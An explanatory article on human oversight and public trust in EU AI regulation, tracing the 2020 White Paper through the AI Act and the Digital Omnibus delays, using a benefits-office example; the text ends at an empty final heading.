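# Human oversight and public trust in EU rules for AI: the 2020 White Paper, the law that followed, and what makes review effective

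## What are the EU's human oversight rules, and where do they come from?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system, judge its outputs and step in where needed. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will require companies and public bodies to have people oversee systems that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The earliest of these obligations takes effect on 2 December 2027. Until then, the broadest EU rule on human oversight is an older provision in data protection law, narrower than the AI Act's, that restricts decisions made by machines alone.

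### A benefits office and its software

Suppose a woman applies to her town's benefits office for housing assistance. The office uses a private company's software to check her application against income records, and the software recommends a refusal. A clerk must then open the file and confirm the refusal before the letter goes out. The clerk may instead reject the recommendation and grant the claim.

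Under Article 3 of the AI Act, the company is the *provider* because it developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. The office is the *deployer* because it uses the system under its own authority. An office is both if it has software built to order and runs it under its own name. It is also both if it puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system, according to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) on the legal blog Data Protection Report.

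The clerk is the *overseer*, the person the office assigns to human oversight. The Act has no single word for this person, but Article 26 requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the clerk disregards, changes or reverses the recommendation, that is an *override*, and Article 14 requires providers to supply systems that allow this.

These duties apply only to *high-risk AI systems*. A system is high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, and point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The office's software therefore qualifies. Legislators included benefits because, according to Recital 58, claimants typically depend on the payments and are in a vulnerable position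 towards the authority that makes them. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

In its guidance on *Essential Services*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, excludes from this category software that only decides which case handler should assess a claim, because it does not evaluate the claimant. It also excludes a tool that uses anonymised data to suggest suitable support services and pre-fill the forms.

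In draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the Commission said that a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision, according to Data Protection Report. If the final guidelines keep that reading, an office using such a system cannot avoid the high-risk duties just by having someone confirm its decisions.

The clerk's presence does not guarantee the claimant much either. After seeing the software get several hundred cases right, the clerk may start confirming its outputs without reading them. This tendency to rely too much on a system's output is called *automation bias*. Article 14 names it and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, leads people to reject an output even when following it would be better. A clerk who stops trusting the software after one notorious error may then decide claims worse than the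 software would have.

### Three ways to arrange oversight

The clerk who confirms every refusal is a *human in the loop*, a person who intervenes in each decision. The office could instead have used a *human on the loop*, where the software would send out decisions by itself while the clerk watched on a screen and stopped any that looked wrong. With a *human in command*, the office's managers would decide which types of claim the software may handle, set limits such as a maximum sum, and review the refusal and error rates every month, with the power to switch the system off.

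The Commission used all three labels in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which said that intervention in every decision is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". For the Commission, a human on the loop could also intervene while engineers were still designing the system, whereas *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper on the ways such arrangements fail, reserves the label for supervisors who intervene only when necessary. The paper also adds a category, human-out-of-the-loop, for systems that run without direct human input. "Human in command" is the loosest of the terms. In the Commission's version, it extends to the system's economic, social and legal effects, and includes the choice not to use AI in a particular situation. Article 14 contains none of these labels and requires oversight measures to fit the risks, the system's autonomy and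 the context of use.

The choice affects when an office can discover a mistake. A clerk who approves each refusal can catch a wrong one before the claimant receives it, but must read every file. Monthly figures can reveal a pattern that no single file would show, such as the software refusing single parents unusually often, but only after the letters have gone out. Largely for this reason, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). An office can also use both methods.

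### "Meaningful" and "effective" oversight

A person can occupy any of these positions without achieving anything. The EDPS therefore distinguishes *meaningful* from *effective* oversight. Oversight is meaningful when the person actively helps improve the decisions, rather than going through a formality, and has the power and position to monitor the system in substance. It is effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm and making decisions fairer and more reliable.

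The two definitions overlap, since both include better decisions, but they are worth separating because the first is mostly about the overseer's situation and the second about results. The clerk may have an hour for each file, full access to the income records and freedom to grant the claim, and still fail to notice that the software has confused the applicant with a namesake. This is a *meaningful review*, which is a review by someone with the authority, information, competence and time to change the decision, but it was ineffective for this applicant. *Formal oversight* is a broader term for any human step that exists on paper, whether or not it can change an outcome.

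Poland's public employment service used a system similar to the benefits office's from 2014 to 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories, using data such as age, education and work history, and the category determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override it but little power to do so in practice. According to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when or how to override, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to check against the individual case. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

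The EDPS did not offer its definitions as legal interpretation. Article 3 of the AI Act defines more than sixty terms, including "deep fake" and "floating-point operation", but not human oversight. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively", but the Act does not define that word either.

### From data protection law to the AI Act

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the oldest of the rules described here. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of housing assistance has such effects. Whether the clerk's click takes the refusal outside Article 22 depends on how meaningfully the clerk reviews it.

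The broader idea that people should oversee AI systems, whether or not the systems take decisions alone, entered EU policy as ethical guidance. The Commission set up a high-level expert group on AI, which published draft guidelines in December 2018. The group delivered a revised version in March 2019, after a consultation that drew 511 responses. In the group's view, trustworthy AI had to comply with the law, fulfil ethical principles and be robust. The group derived seven requirements from this, the first of which was human agency and oversight. The others were safe and robust technology, privacy and sound data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups of people, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

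The Commission supported these guidelines on 8 April 2019, in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*. They created no new legal obligations. The Commission then invited companies and public administrations to try out the experts' assessment list, starting in June 2019. It defended the guidelines partly on commercial grounds, arguing that people who distrust AI will be reluctant to use it and that a reputation for trustworthy products would give European companies an advantage over their competitors.

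In the 2019 text, the Commission held that, other things being equal, a system that people can oversee less needs more extensive testing and stricter governance. On this view, if the clerk at the benefits office saw only one refusal in fifty, the office would need better evidence that the software is right. The AI Act leaves less room for this trade-off because it requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out testing and also provide oversight measures. Article 14 is aimed in particular at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements.

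In its February 2020 White Paper on AI, the Commission proposed requiring human oversight of high-risk uses by law. A draft regulation followed in 2021, with rules that depended on the level of risk. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, made several changes, including adding a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots (European Parliament research service, *AI Act*, 2025, updated in October 2026). The AI Act was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to apply later, in stages.

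### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for the products in Annex I. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a wider package of digital legislation, which the law firm White & Case describes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The proposal to postpone them became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

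According to the Regulation's own text, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council took its decision on 29 June, and the Regulation was signed on 8 July. Parliament's record of the vote (2026) also gives 16 June. The Parliament's research service wrongly gives the adoption date as 29 May. The Official Journal published the Regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first set of high-risk duties would have begun.

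Legislators gave their reasons in two of the Regulation's recitals. The technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, as was other guidance, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would put the start of the duties at risk and raise the cost of compliance without justification. According to the Parliament's research service, the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025.

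The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. These dates are fixed, so they will hold even if the standards are late again, unless the legislators change them a second time. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, so the duty to arrange human oversight is the same as in 2024.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only given itself more time. That seems right about the oversight duties, though it is a complaint only for those who wanted different duties. For a benefits claimant, the problem is the delay itself, because for sixteen more months (Raposo counts seventeen) the AI Act does not oblige the office to have a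 competent person with real authority oversee the refusal.

### What applies in December 2026

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duty, bans on eight practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, apart from the high-risk duties |
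| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including human oversight, for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, including human oversight, for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

As of December 2026, neither the benefits office nor its supplier has a duty under the AI Act to arrange human oversight. The GDPR already binds the office, as does the Act's AI literacy duty in Article 4, which concerns what staff know about the systems they work with. The Omnibus softened that duty. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they have to take measures that support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a specific level. The office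 should therefore offer its clerk some instruction, but the Act does not yet require the clerk to be competent to judge the software's recommendations.

The high-risk duties will not apply to every office's software on 2 December 2027. If the supplier first put the software on the market before that date and does not significantly change its design afterwards, the supplier and the office have until 2 August 2030 to comply, because the software is meant for public authorities. The extension depends on when the first unit of the same type and model went on the market, so an office that installs an identical copy in 2029 also has until August 2030. Annex III also covers credit scoring by private deployers, but the Regulation sets no final date for a bank that keeps an old scoring system with an unchanged design.

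## What forms of human oversight did the 2020 White Paper propose?

The human oversight duties in the AI Act grew out of less than a page in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020. A white paper sets out policy options for public comment and creates no legal duties. The Commission proposed six kinds of requirement for high-risk uses of AI. One was human oversight, and others covered training data, record-keeping and accuracy.

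The Commission argued that human oversight would help to keep AI from undermining human autonomy or causing other harm. More than 350 organisations had tried out the expert group's assessment list, and the Commission concluded from their feedback that the rules in many economic sectors did not specifically cover oversight. In its opinion on the White Paper, the EDPS (2020) replied that the GDPR already covered oversight wherever an organisation processes personal data, through Article 22 and the general principle of accountability. The EDPS still welcomed the proposal because it went further than Article 22 and would involve people in every high-risk use, including those where a person already makes the final decision.

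### The four forms

The type and degree of oversight would depend on the system's purpose and its possible effects on people. The European Commission gave four examples of oversight and said the list was not exhaustive.

| Form | Who acts, and when | The Commission's example |
|---|---|---|
| Validation beforehand | A reviewer, before the output takes effect | Only a person may refuse an application for social security benefits |
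| Review afterwards | A reviewer, once the output has taken effect | Software may refuse a credit card, but a person must be able to review the refusal |
| Live monitoring | Someone watching the system as it runs | A driverless car has a stop button or procedure for when a person judges it unsafe |
| Limits set at design | Engineers, before anyone uses the system | A driverless car stops operating in poor visibility, or always keeps a certain distance from the vehicle ahead |

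The social security example is almost the same as the housing claim at the benefits office. Suppose the software confuses the applicant with a namesake who earns more, and recommends a refusal. If a clerk has to validate the recommendation before it takes effect, the clerk could discover the mix-up before the applicant loses anything. To do so, the clerk needs to see the income records as well as the software's conclusion, and to have enough time to compare the records with the application.

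The Commission's wording leaves unclear how much the clerk would have to do. Under the general description, a person would review and validate the software's output, but in the example, only a person may refuse a claim. Validating means starting from the software's answer, but a clerk who has to make the decision may start from the file. The example also covers only refusals, so if the software could grant claims by itself, nobody would check for an overpayment that the office might later reclaim.

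If review came afterwards, the refusal letter would go out automatically, and the woman would go without the money until someone looked at her file again. Waiting for a credit card is easier than waiting for rent money. The Commission required only that review be possible and did not specify who would start it. If she has to request it, she must know that she can and suspect that something is wrong. Later review does let her tell the reviewer things the software did not know, for example that she never worked for the employer in the records. The office can also concentrate on disputed files, but it will then miss every error that nobody disputes.

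The Dublin think tank IIEA, in *The EU Commission’s White Paper on AI*, assumed that a passenger could press the stop button. This could work in a car because the passenger may see the danger, and because a stationary car is usually safer than one that is driving badly. The benefits office has neither advantage. A wrong refusal looks just like a correct one on a screen, so a supervisor watching the decisions go out would probably miss the namesake. The supervisor might notice that refusals had doubled since that morning's software update, and could then halt the system, but claimants would have to wait unless clerks were ready to take over.

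The supplier's engineers could set a limit at the design stage by programming the software to make no recommendation, and to pass the file to a clerk, if an applicant's name matches more than one income record. This would stop the automatic refusal even if nobody was monitoring the system. However, the engineers would have to foresee the problem, and the software would have to be able to detect it. Elsewhere in the White Paper, the European Commission argued that when a system keeps learning in use, its designers may be unable to anticipate or prevent some of the resulting bias. The EDPS disagreed, saying that developers can and must measure and correct bias while a system is running. If so, someone has to keep revising the limits after the system goes into use.

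Whether a design limit counts as human oversight is also debatable, since no person needs to be present when it takes effect. Koulu's (2020) legal study of EU policy, *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, describes the car in the example as handing control to a person, but the Commission wrote only that the car would stop operating.

None of the four examples involves anyone checking aggregate results, such as monthly refusal rates. This omission is surprising because the European Commission warned in the same document that a biased system could discriminate against many people without the "social control mechanisms that govern human behaviour". The Commission also left out an option from its 2019 text, deciding not to use AI in a particular situation.

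### Which uses the proposal covered

An AI application would generally count as high-risk only if it met two tests. First, it had to be used in a sector where significant risks are to be expected. A future law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the European Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, possibly including social security. Second, the particular use had to be likely to create significant risks. Regulators could judge this by the effects on people, such as legal or similarly significant effects on their rights, a risk of injury or death, or effects they cannot reasonably avoid. A hospital's appointment software would meet the first test but normally fail the second.

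The housing software would probably have met both tests. The credit card software might not have, because the Commission did not name finance among its sectors. Unless the final list had included finance, a bank could have been exempt from the oversight duty, even though the Commission used a bank's decision to illustrate it.

The White Paper proposed treating some uses of AI as high-risk in any sector. These included recruitment, other situations affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance in public places, for instance by comparing their faces with a database. The Commission added "other intrusive surveillance technologies" without listing them.

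Many respondents disliked the sector test. The EDPS wanted the sector to serve only as a sign that the risk should be assessed. It called the proposal "all or nothing", in contrast to the GDPR, under which everyone who processes personal data has some duties and riskier processing brings more. Writing for the AI Now Institute, Kak, Richardson and Dobbe (2020) argued in *Submission to the European Commission on “White Paper on AI”* that the rules should depend on a system's impact, whatever the sector. They warned that judgements of risk leave a lot of room for discretion. A New York City task force had suggested that spreadsheets might be exempt from its rules, although officials elsewhere had used them to automate decisions, with harmful results.

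Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann (2020), in *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the German think tank cep, supported the focus on risk. They worried instead that the definition could be too broad, since a use might qualify by having even a small legal effect.

The European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) gives contradictory figures on whether new requirements should apply only to high-risk uses. In the text, 43% of respondents agreed and 31% had doubts, but the chart shows roughly the reverse. The text is probably right, because the same document puts agreement at 39% among citizens and 55% among businesses, both well above 31%. Only 449 of the 1,215 participants answered the question about the two tests themselves, and 59% of their answers were favourable.

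### Who would have to arrange oversight

The European Commission wanted each duty to fall on whoever was best placed to address the risk. Developers can deal with risks that arise while they build a system, but they may have little control over what happens once others use it. Duties concerning use should therefore fall on the deployer.

The Commission did not apply this principle to the four forms of oversight, but doing so is not hard for the housing software. The supplier is best placed to program the rule about duplicate names or build a switch that halts the system. The office decides how many files the clerk gets in a day. Validation beforehand depends on both, because the clerk cannot check the income records if the supplier's software does not display them.

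Responsibility for data is harder to divide. The IIEA asked how far developers must make a system filter out inappropriate data, and how far users must avoid entering it. In the case of the namesake, the supplier could blame the office's records and the office could blame the supplier's matching.

The principle covers only the duty to prevent harm. The Commission treated compensation as a separate question, and EU law already made producers liable for defective products. Koulu also points to the risk that the individual overseer ends up with the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is blamed for an automated system they had little control over. A clerk with three minutes per file could easily end up in that position.

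### What the proposal left open

The European Commission called for "appropriate involvement by human beings" but did not describe the people involved. It did not specify what an overseer should know, how long a review should take, or whether a clerk could reject the software's recommendation without a manager's consent. It did not ask for overseers to be independent of people who benefit from a particular answer, such as a manager with a savings target. It also proposed no measure of success, such as the share of wrong refusals that reviewers should catch. An office could have argued that a person had validated each refusal even if a clerk had spent only ten seconds on it.

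The Commission was still consulting on options and promised to specify the requirements later, but it could already have drawn on more precise wording. According to Koulu, European data protection authorities had said in their guidelines on Article 22 that an overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The legal news site Mondaq (2020) reported that the European Parliament stressed in a February 2020 resolution that humans must always be responsible and able to overrule decisions, particularly when professional services use automated decision-making.

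Koulu objected that the Commission had not explained how the overseer and the system must interact to protect the person affected. Without that, oversight could become an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. Koulu argued that oversight appeals to policymakers partly because it is easy to document, since logs can record that someone pressed the button. Koulu added that people generally supervise automated systems badly, because routine monitoring is boring, frequent alerts tire them, and they come to trust the output. This last argument relies on older automation research, and Koulu did not test any of the four forms.

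### Reactions to the oversight proposal

The European Commission reported that between 83% and 91% of respondents to the consultation rated each of the six requirements as important or very important. This shows broad support for human oversight among people who chose to respond, but not for any particular form of it.

Gasparotti and colleagues supported having several forms of oversight. They thought a person should have to approve a system's output first if it could lead to someone's death, and that a chance of redress afterwards might be enough for other systems. On that reasoning, a housing claim might have received only review afterwards, which is less oversight than in the Commission's example. They also warned that companies would lose some of the benefits of automating long and tedious tasks if they always had to guarantee human oversight. The IIEA also welcomed the requirement, but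 cautioned that strict rules on human involvement could make some systems less safe and asked the Commission to clarify the trade-off.

Two respondents noticed that the Commission had not dealt with automation bias. The EDPS wanted the Commission to add it to its list of risks, and cited a report for the Council of Europe which suggested that officials may trust a system more if they fear punishment for ignoring its results. In *Input on the European Commission White Paper “On Artificial Intelligence”*, Schaake, Appel and colleagues at Stanford University (2020) proposed training on automation bias. They also argued that developers should test systems together with the people who will use them, and suggested that the law might require a human in the loop for employment decisions.

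Kak and colleagues made the most far-reaching criticism, and training would not have satisfied them. They cited experiments in which people could not reliably tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and explanations of the predictions did little to help. They therefore rejected the assumption that a decision is less risky because a person takes the final step, using the Commission's social security example as an illustration. They wanted an assessment, before any system was deployed, of whether people, including those it affects, could meaningfully oversee it. If they could not, Kak and colleagues wanted the law to forbid its use, especially in sensitive areas such as welfare. The digital rights network EDRi (2020) also called for clear legal limits on impermissible uses.

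The Commission's proposal would have required the benefits office to have a person review the software's recommendation before refusing a claim. Under the proposal from Kak and colleagues, the office would first have had to show that this person could recognise a wrong recommendation. If it could not show this, it would have had to stop using the software.

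## How did the White Paper expect to win public trust, and what came of it?

The proposals on human oversight were part of a wider plan to make people more willing to use AI. In the White Paper, the European Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", alongside a lack of investment and skills. It expected clear European rules to build trust among consumers and businesses, who would then adopt the technology faster.

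This works only if the rules raise trust and greater trust leads to more use. The White Paper offered no evidence for either step, but it described the worries behind them. Citizens feared being powerless against algorithms whose workings they could not see, and companies did not know which rules would apply to them. The Commission also worried that separate national schemes would split the market and weaken trust. Denmark had just launched a prototype "Data Ethics Seal", and Malta had a voluntary certification system for AI.

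### The proposed measures

Most of the measures would have worked out of public view. Under the European Commission's plan, developers of high-risk systems would have had to keep records of their training and test data, how they selected it, and how they programmed and trained the system. In some cases they would also have had to keep the data itself. If the benefits software confused an applicant with a namesake, an inspector could have traced the error to its source. The Commission also hoped that record-keeping would make developers think about the rules earlier. But its list covered only how developers built a system, so a benefits office would not have had to record how often its clerks overrode the software or how long they spent on each file.

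The White Paper proposed that developers tell deployers what a system was for, when it could be expected to work and how accurate it should be. Citizens would also be told when they were dealing with a machine rather than a person, unless this was obvious. That would help somebody typing questions to a chatbot, but a woman who applies for housing assistance on a paper form never deals with the software herself, so under this duty nobody would have had to tell her that it had recommended a refusal. The GDPR filled part of this gap, because it already required organisations to disclose solely automated decisions.

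High-risk systems would also have needed a *conformity assessment*, which checks that a system meets the legal requirements before it goes on the market. This could have included tests of the algorithm and the training data. If the data fell short, the developer might have had to retrain the system. Systems that keep learning might have needed repeated checks. The Commission conceded that some requirements, such as the information duties, do not suit an advance check. Human oversight is arguably another such requirement. Before the software is sold, an inspector can see whether it displays the income records, but not whether an office will give its clerk time to read them.

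Testing centres would have carried out independent audits, which the Commission expected to increase trust. National authorities would have formed a European network to share experience, issue guidance and advise on technical standards, while existing regulators in areas such as finance and data protection kept their powers. People harmed by any AI system, high-risk or not, would have had effective access to the courts. The Commission recognised that they might struggle to get the evidence they needed and asked for views on adapting the burden of proof.

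The last measure was a voluntary quality label for AI that was not high-risk. A company could have displayed the label on its product if it agreed to follow the high-risk requirements, or a similar set, which would then have been binding. Of all the measures, the label was most clearly aimed at ordinary users, who could have recognised a labelled product without knowing the rules behind it.

### What the consultation found

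The public consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020. According to the European Commission's final report, 42% of respondents wanted a new law, 33% thought existing law might have gaps, and only 3% considered it fully sufficient. Among small and medium-sized companies, 41% wanted a new law, compared with 11% of large companies. One possible reason is that small companies have no famous brand to reassure customers, so they gain more from a general rise in trust.

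Respondents rated clear rules on liability and safety as the most important requirement, with 72% calling them very important, compared with 63% for human oversight and 55% for record-keeping. On enforcement, 62% supported combining checks before and after a product reaches the market, and 3% wanted only later checks. External conformity assessment had explicit support from 28% of respondents, and self-assessment from 21%. Businesses leaned towards self-assessment, while civil society groups wanted independent bodies involved and worried that authorities would lack resources. Most respondents (61%) wanted the EU to revise its product liability law to cover particular risks from AI.

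Half of respondents believed in the label much or very much, 34% did not, and 16% had no opinion. The written comments were more negative, for conflicting reasons. Some people distrusted self-regulation, others thought the label would cost too much, and some expected it to favour big companies that could afford it. Civil society groups warned of a false sense of security.

Most of the measures became law in some form, although several do not apply yet. This does not mean they would make anyone trust AI more.

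| Proposed measure | What became of it by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Record-keeping | The AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, from December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| Conformity assessment | It starts to matter on the same dates as the other high-risk duties, and providers will check most Annex III systems themselves |
| Testing centres | The EU funds facilities where developers can test products before selling them |
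| Redress in court | A revised product liability directive covers software from 9 December 2026, but the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 |
| Network of authorities | National authorities now meet in a European AI Board, and the Commission has its own AI Office |
| Quality label | The Commission dropped it before proposing the AI Act in 2021 |
| Information for citizens | Duties concerning chatbots and AI-generated content began in August 2026, and those concerning high-risk decisions follow in December 2027 |

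### Why the label disappeared

The Commission dropped the label despite considerable political support. In June 2020 the Council asked for a voluntary label to increase trust, and ministries from 14 member states later did the same. Parliament also envisaged one for AI that was not high-risk. In a survey of 500 German companies by the technical inspection association TÜV, 84% wanted AI products to be clearly marked for users. TÜV has an interest in that result, however, because its members inspect and certify products.

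While preparing the AI Act, the Commission considered a voluntary label instead of binding rules. Providers who joined would have assessed their own systems against five requirements, including human oversight. National authorities would have checked compliance, and could have suspended the label or imposed fines. Deployers would have had no duties. A benefits office could therefore have bought labelled software with every feature a reviewer needs and assigned nobody to review its recommendations. The Commission also doubted that enough companies would join, and expected people to trust legal requirements they could enforce in court more than voluntary commitments.

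It then considered combining a binding law for high-risk systems with a label for lower-risk AI. It rejected this too, because the scheme could be too complex and costly for small companies and would need standards for a huge variety of products. It also thought people might confuse the label with the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, which high-risk systems would carry. The mixed response to the consultation was another reason for rejecting the label.

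The Commission chose voluntary codes of conduct instead, which Article 95 of the AI Act encourages. Under the Commission's original plan, industry groups would write the codes and companies would assess their own compliance, without a label or Commission approval. Customers would have to find out that a company had signed a code, then read it to see what the company had promised. Work on labels continues outside the legislation. In a project report on a "Trust Label", the ADR Association (2025) analysed existing AI trust labels and used the AI Act's mandatory requirements to build a framework for assessing them.

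### The public database

The White Paper did not include a public register of AI systems. According to the European Commission, civil society groups repeatedly asked for one in their responses, covering automated decision-making systems generally. Article 71 of the AI Act provides for a narrower register, an EU database of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, most of it open to the public.

Under Article 49, the company that supplies the benefits software must register it before putting it on the market. The benefits office must also register that it uses the software, because it is a public authority. A bank that uses a high-risk credit scoring system does not have to register that use, so the public could find the system in the database without learning which banks use it. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the database that the public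 cannot see, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

The woman whose claim the office refused could learn from the database that the office uses AI to assess claims and what the software is for. The entry should also include the supplier's instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. She or an advice centre could then compare them with what the office does. She would not learn from the entry how the software assessed her claim, how often clerks reject its recommendations, or how often they are right to do so.

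Because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, she cannot count on finding the software there before December 2027. An older system may not appear until August 2030.

### Telling people that AI is involved

Article 50 of the AI Act turned the White Paper's idea about chatbots into law. Providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system tries to recognise their emotions or categorise them by their biometric data.

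These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. In a consultation on draft guidelines, which the industry association ACT reproduced in its response, the Commission said they should help people recognise AI and foster trust in the information they encounter. The Commission is also supporting a voluntary code on marking and labelling content. Independent experts wrote its second draft after feedback from hundreds of participants, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026).

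Under Article 50, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must normally disclose that AI generated it. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Readers then rely on the review without knowing that the text came from AI. If an editor skims an article for ten seconds and misses an invented statistic, the publisher will probably claim the exception anyway.

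In its *Position Statement* on Article 50, the think tank interface argued that trust in AI requires more than transparency. It also supported keeping labels separate from decisions on whether content is legal. A label shows that a video is artificial, but a labelled video may still be defamatory and an unlabelled one may be harmless.

A different provision covers the housing applicant. Article 26 requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. This goes further than the White Paper, because it applies even if the person never interacts with the system and even if a clerk takes the final decision. But the duty does not start until December 2027, sixteen months after customers gained the right to know that a shop's chatbot is an AI. The Commission considered a wider duty to disclose automated decisions by systems that are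 not high-risk, but rejected it before its 2021 proposal.

### Does mistrust hold AI back?

In a 2020 survey for the Commission, 65% of European companies called a lack of trust among citizens an obstacle to adopting AI, and a little over a quarter considered it a major one. This is weak evidence about citizens because the survey recorded only what companies believed about them. Around the same time, 42% of European enterprises said they already used at least one AI technology, years before the AI Act. Mistrust had not stopped these enterprises from using AI, although they might have used more without it.

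Other cases are better examples of mistrust having an effect. Some hospitals were reluctant to use uncertified AI to diagnose COVID-19 from CT scans, which slowed its introduction. After claims of discrimination in 2020, IBM stopped selling facial recognition systems, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. Certification could well have reassured the hospitals, but it is less clear whether it would have satisfied critics of police facial recognition, because many of them objected to the police using it at all.

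The link between trust and use is weakest for some of the people the high-risk rules are supposed to protect. Hospitals can decline to buy a product, but a benefits claimant usually cannot choose another benefits office, and the office may adopt AI software whatever claimants think. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) opens by asking whether readers would be comfortable paying for a public service that used AI they did not trust. Many would not be, but they would still have to pay their taxes and apply for their benefits.

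The other step, from rules to trust, depends partly on what people think of those who enforce the rules. In a 2020 survey of consumers in nine member states by the consumer organisation BEUC, about 56% had low trust in authorities to control AI effectively. Companies did worse in a 2019 survey by the technology firm Tieto, where only 12% of respondents in Sweden and Finland trusted them to deal with the ethical dilemmas of AI. Both surveys predate the AI Act, so they cannot show whether it has changed public trust, but they suggest that a certificate will reassure many people only once they trust the authority or company behind it.

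More recent interviews with people in business have produced mixed findings. Companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) said that a single European framework strengthens public trust. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations used AI in their core business. Ten raised the need for "blind faith" in other companies' compliance, five were confused about what the AI Act would mean for them, and two described financial pressure on auditors to approve clients. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own networks, but if people who buy and manage AI systems cannot tell whether a supplier complies, a benefits claimant is unlikely to be able to.

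### Trust and trustworthiness

The European Commission now states on its website that the AI Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". The word "can" makes this a claim about *trustworthiness*, a quality of the system and the organisations behind it, rather than *trust*, which is a person's attitude. Claimants might, for example, distrust accurate benefits software and careful clerks because of a scandal in another town. Or they might trust a friendly, well-designed service that wrongly refuses one claim in ten. Raising trust would help in the first case but do harm in the second, because fewer people would challenge their refusals.

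The legal scholars Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) argue that the EU also conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. In the White Paper, the Commission called trustworthiness a prerequisite for the use of AI, and in its 2021 draft of the AI Act, it proposed to ensure the trustworthiness of high-risk systems through conformity assessments. Those assessments were part of an approach that sorts systems by risk and bans those whose risks are "unacceptable". *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, the later article version of the scholars' paper, shows that a system in effect became trustworthy once its remaining risks were acceptable.

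An acceptable risk may still be a poor reason for a particular person to trust a system. Suppose the benefits software meets every requirement and wrongly recommends refusal in 2% of cases. Legislators might find that rate acceptable because clerks working alone made more mistakes. A claimant would also want to know whether the errors fall mostly on people like her, and whether the office will correct one if she complains. She can't learn either from the average error rate, and both depend on the office as much as the software. After reviewing research on AI in the public sector, Laux and colleagues concluded that it was uncertain whether the Act would create trust among citizens, and that people might trust the systems more or less than they deserved.

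*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* (Ho and Caals, 2024) offers a more sympathetic reading. On their account, the Act creates a division of labour. Instead of examining a system themselves, people can rely on stand-ins for trustworthiness, such as its risk category and CE marking, while regulators oversee certification. People already trust toasters and lifts this way. The arrangement is reasonable, and it is hard to see how a modern economy could do without something like it.

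The CE marking does less to build trust in benefits software than in consumer goods such as toasters. A toaster's buyer can look for the marking, but normally only the benefits office will see the marking on its software. The supplier will usually have carried out the assessment itself. The marking also cannot show whether the office's clerks review the software's recommendations properly, which may matter more for the claimant than anything the supplier did.

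### Does a human reviewer raise trust?

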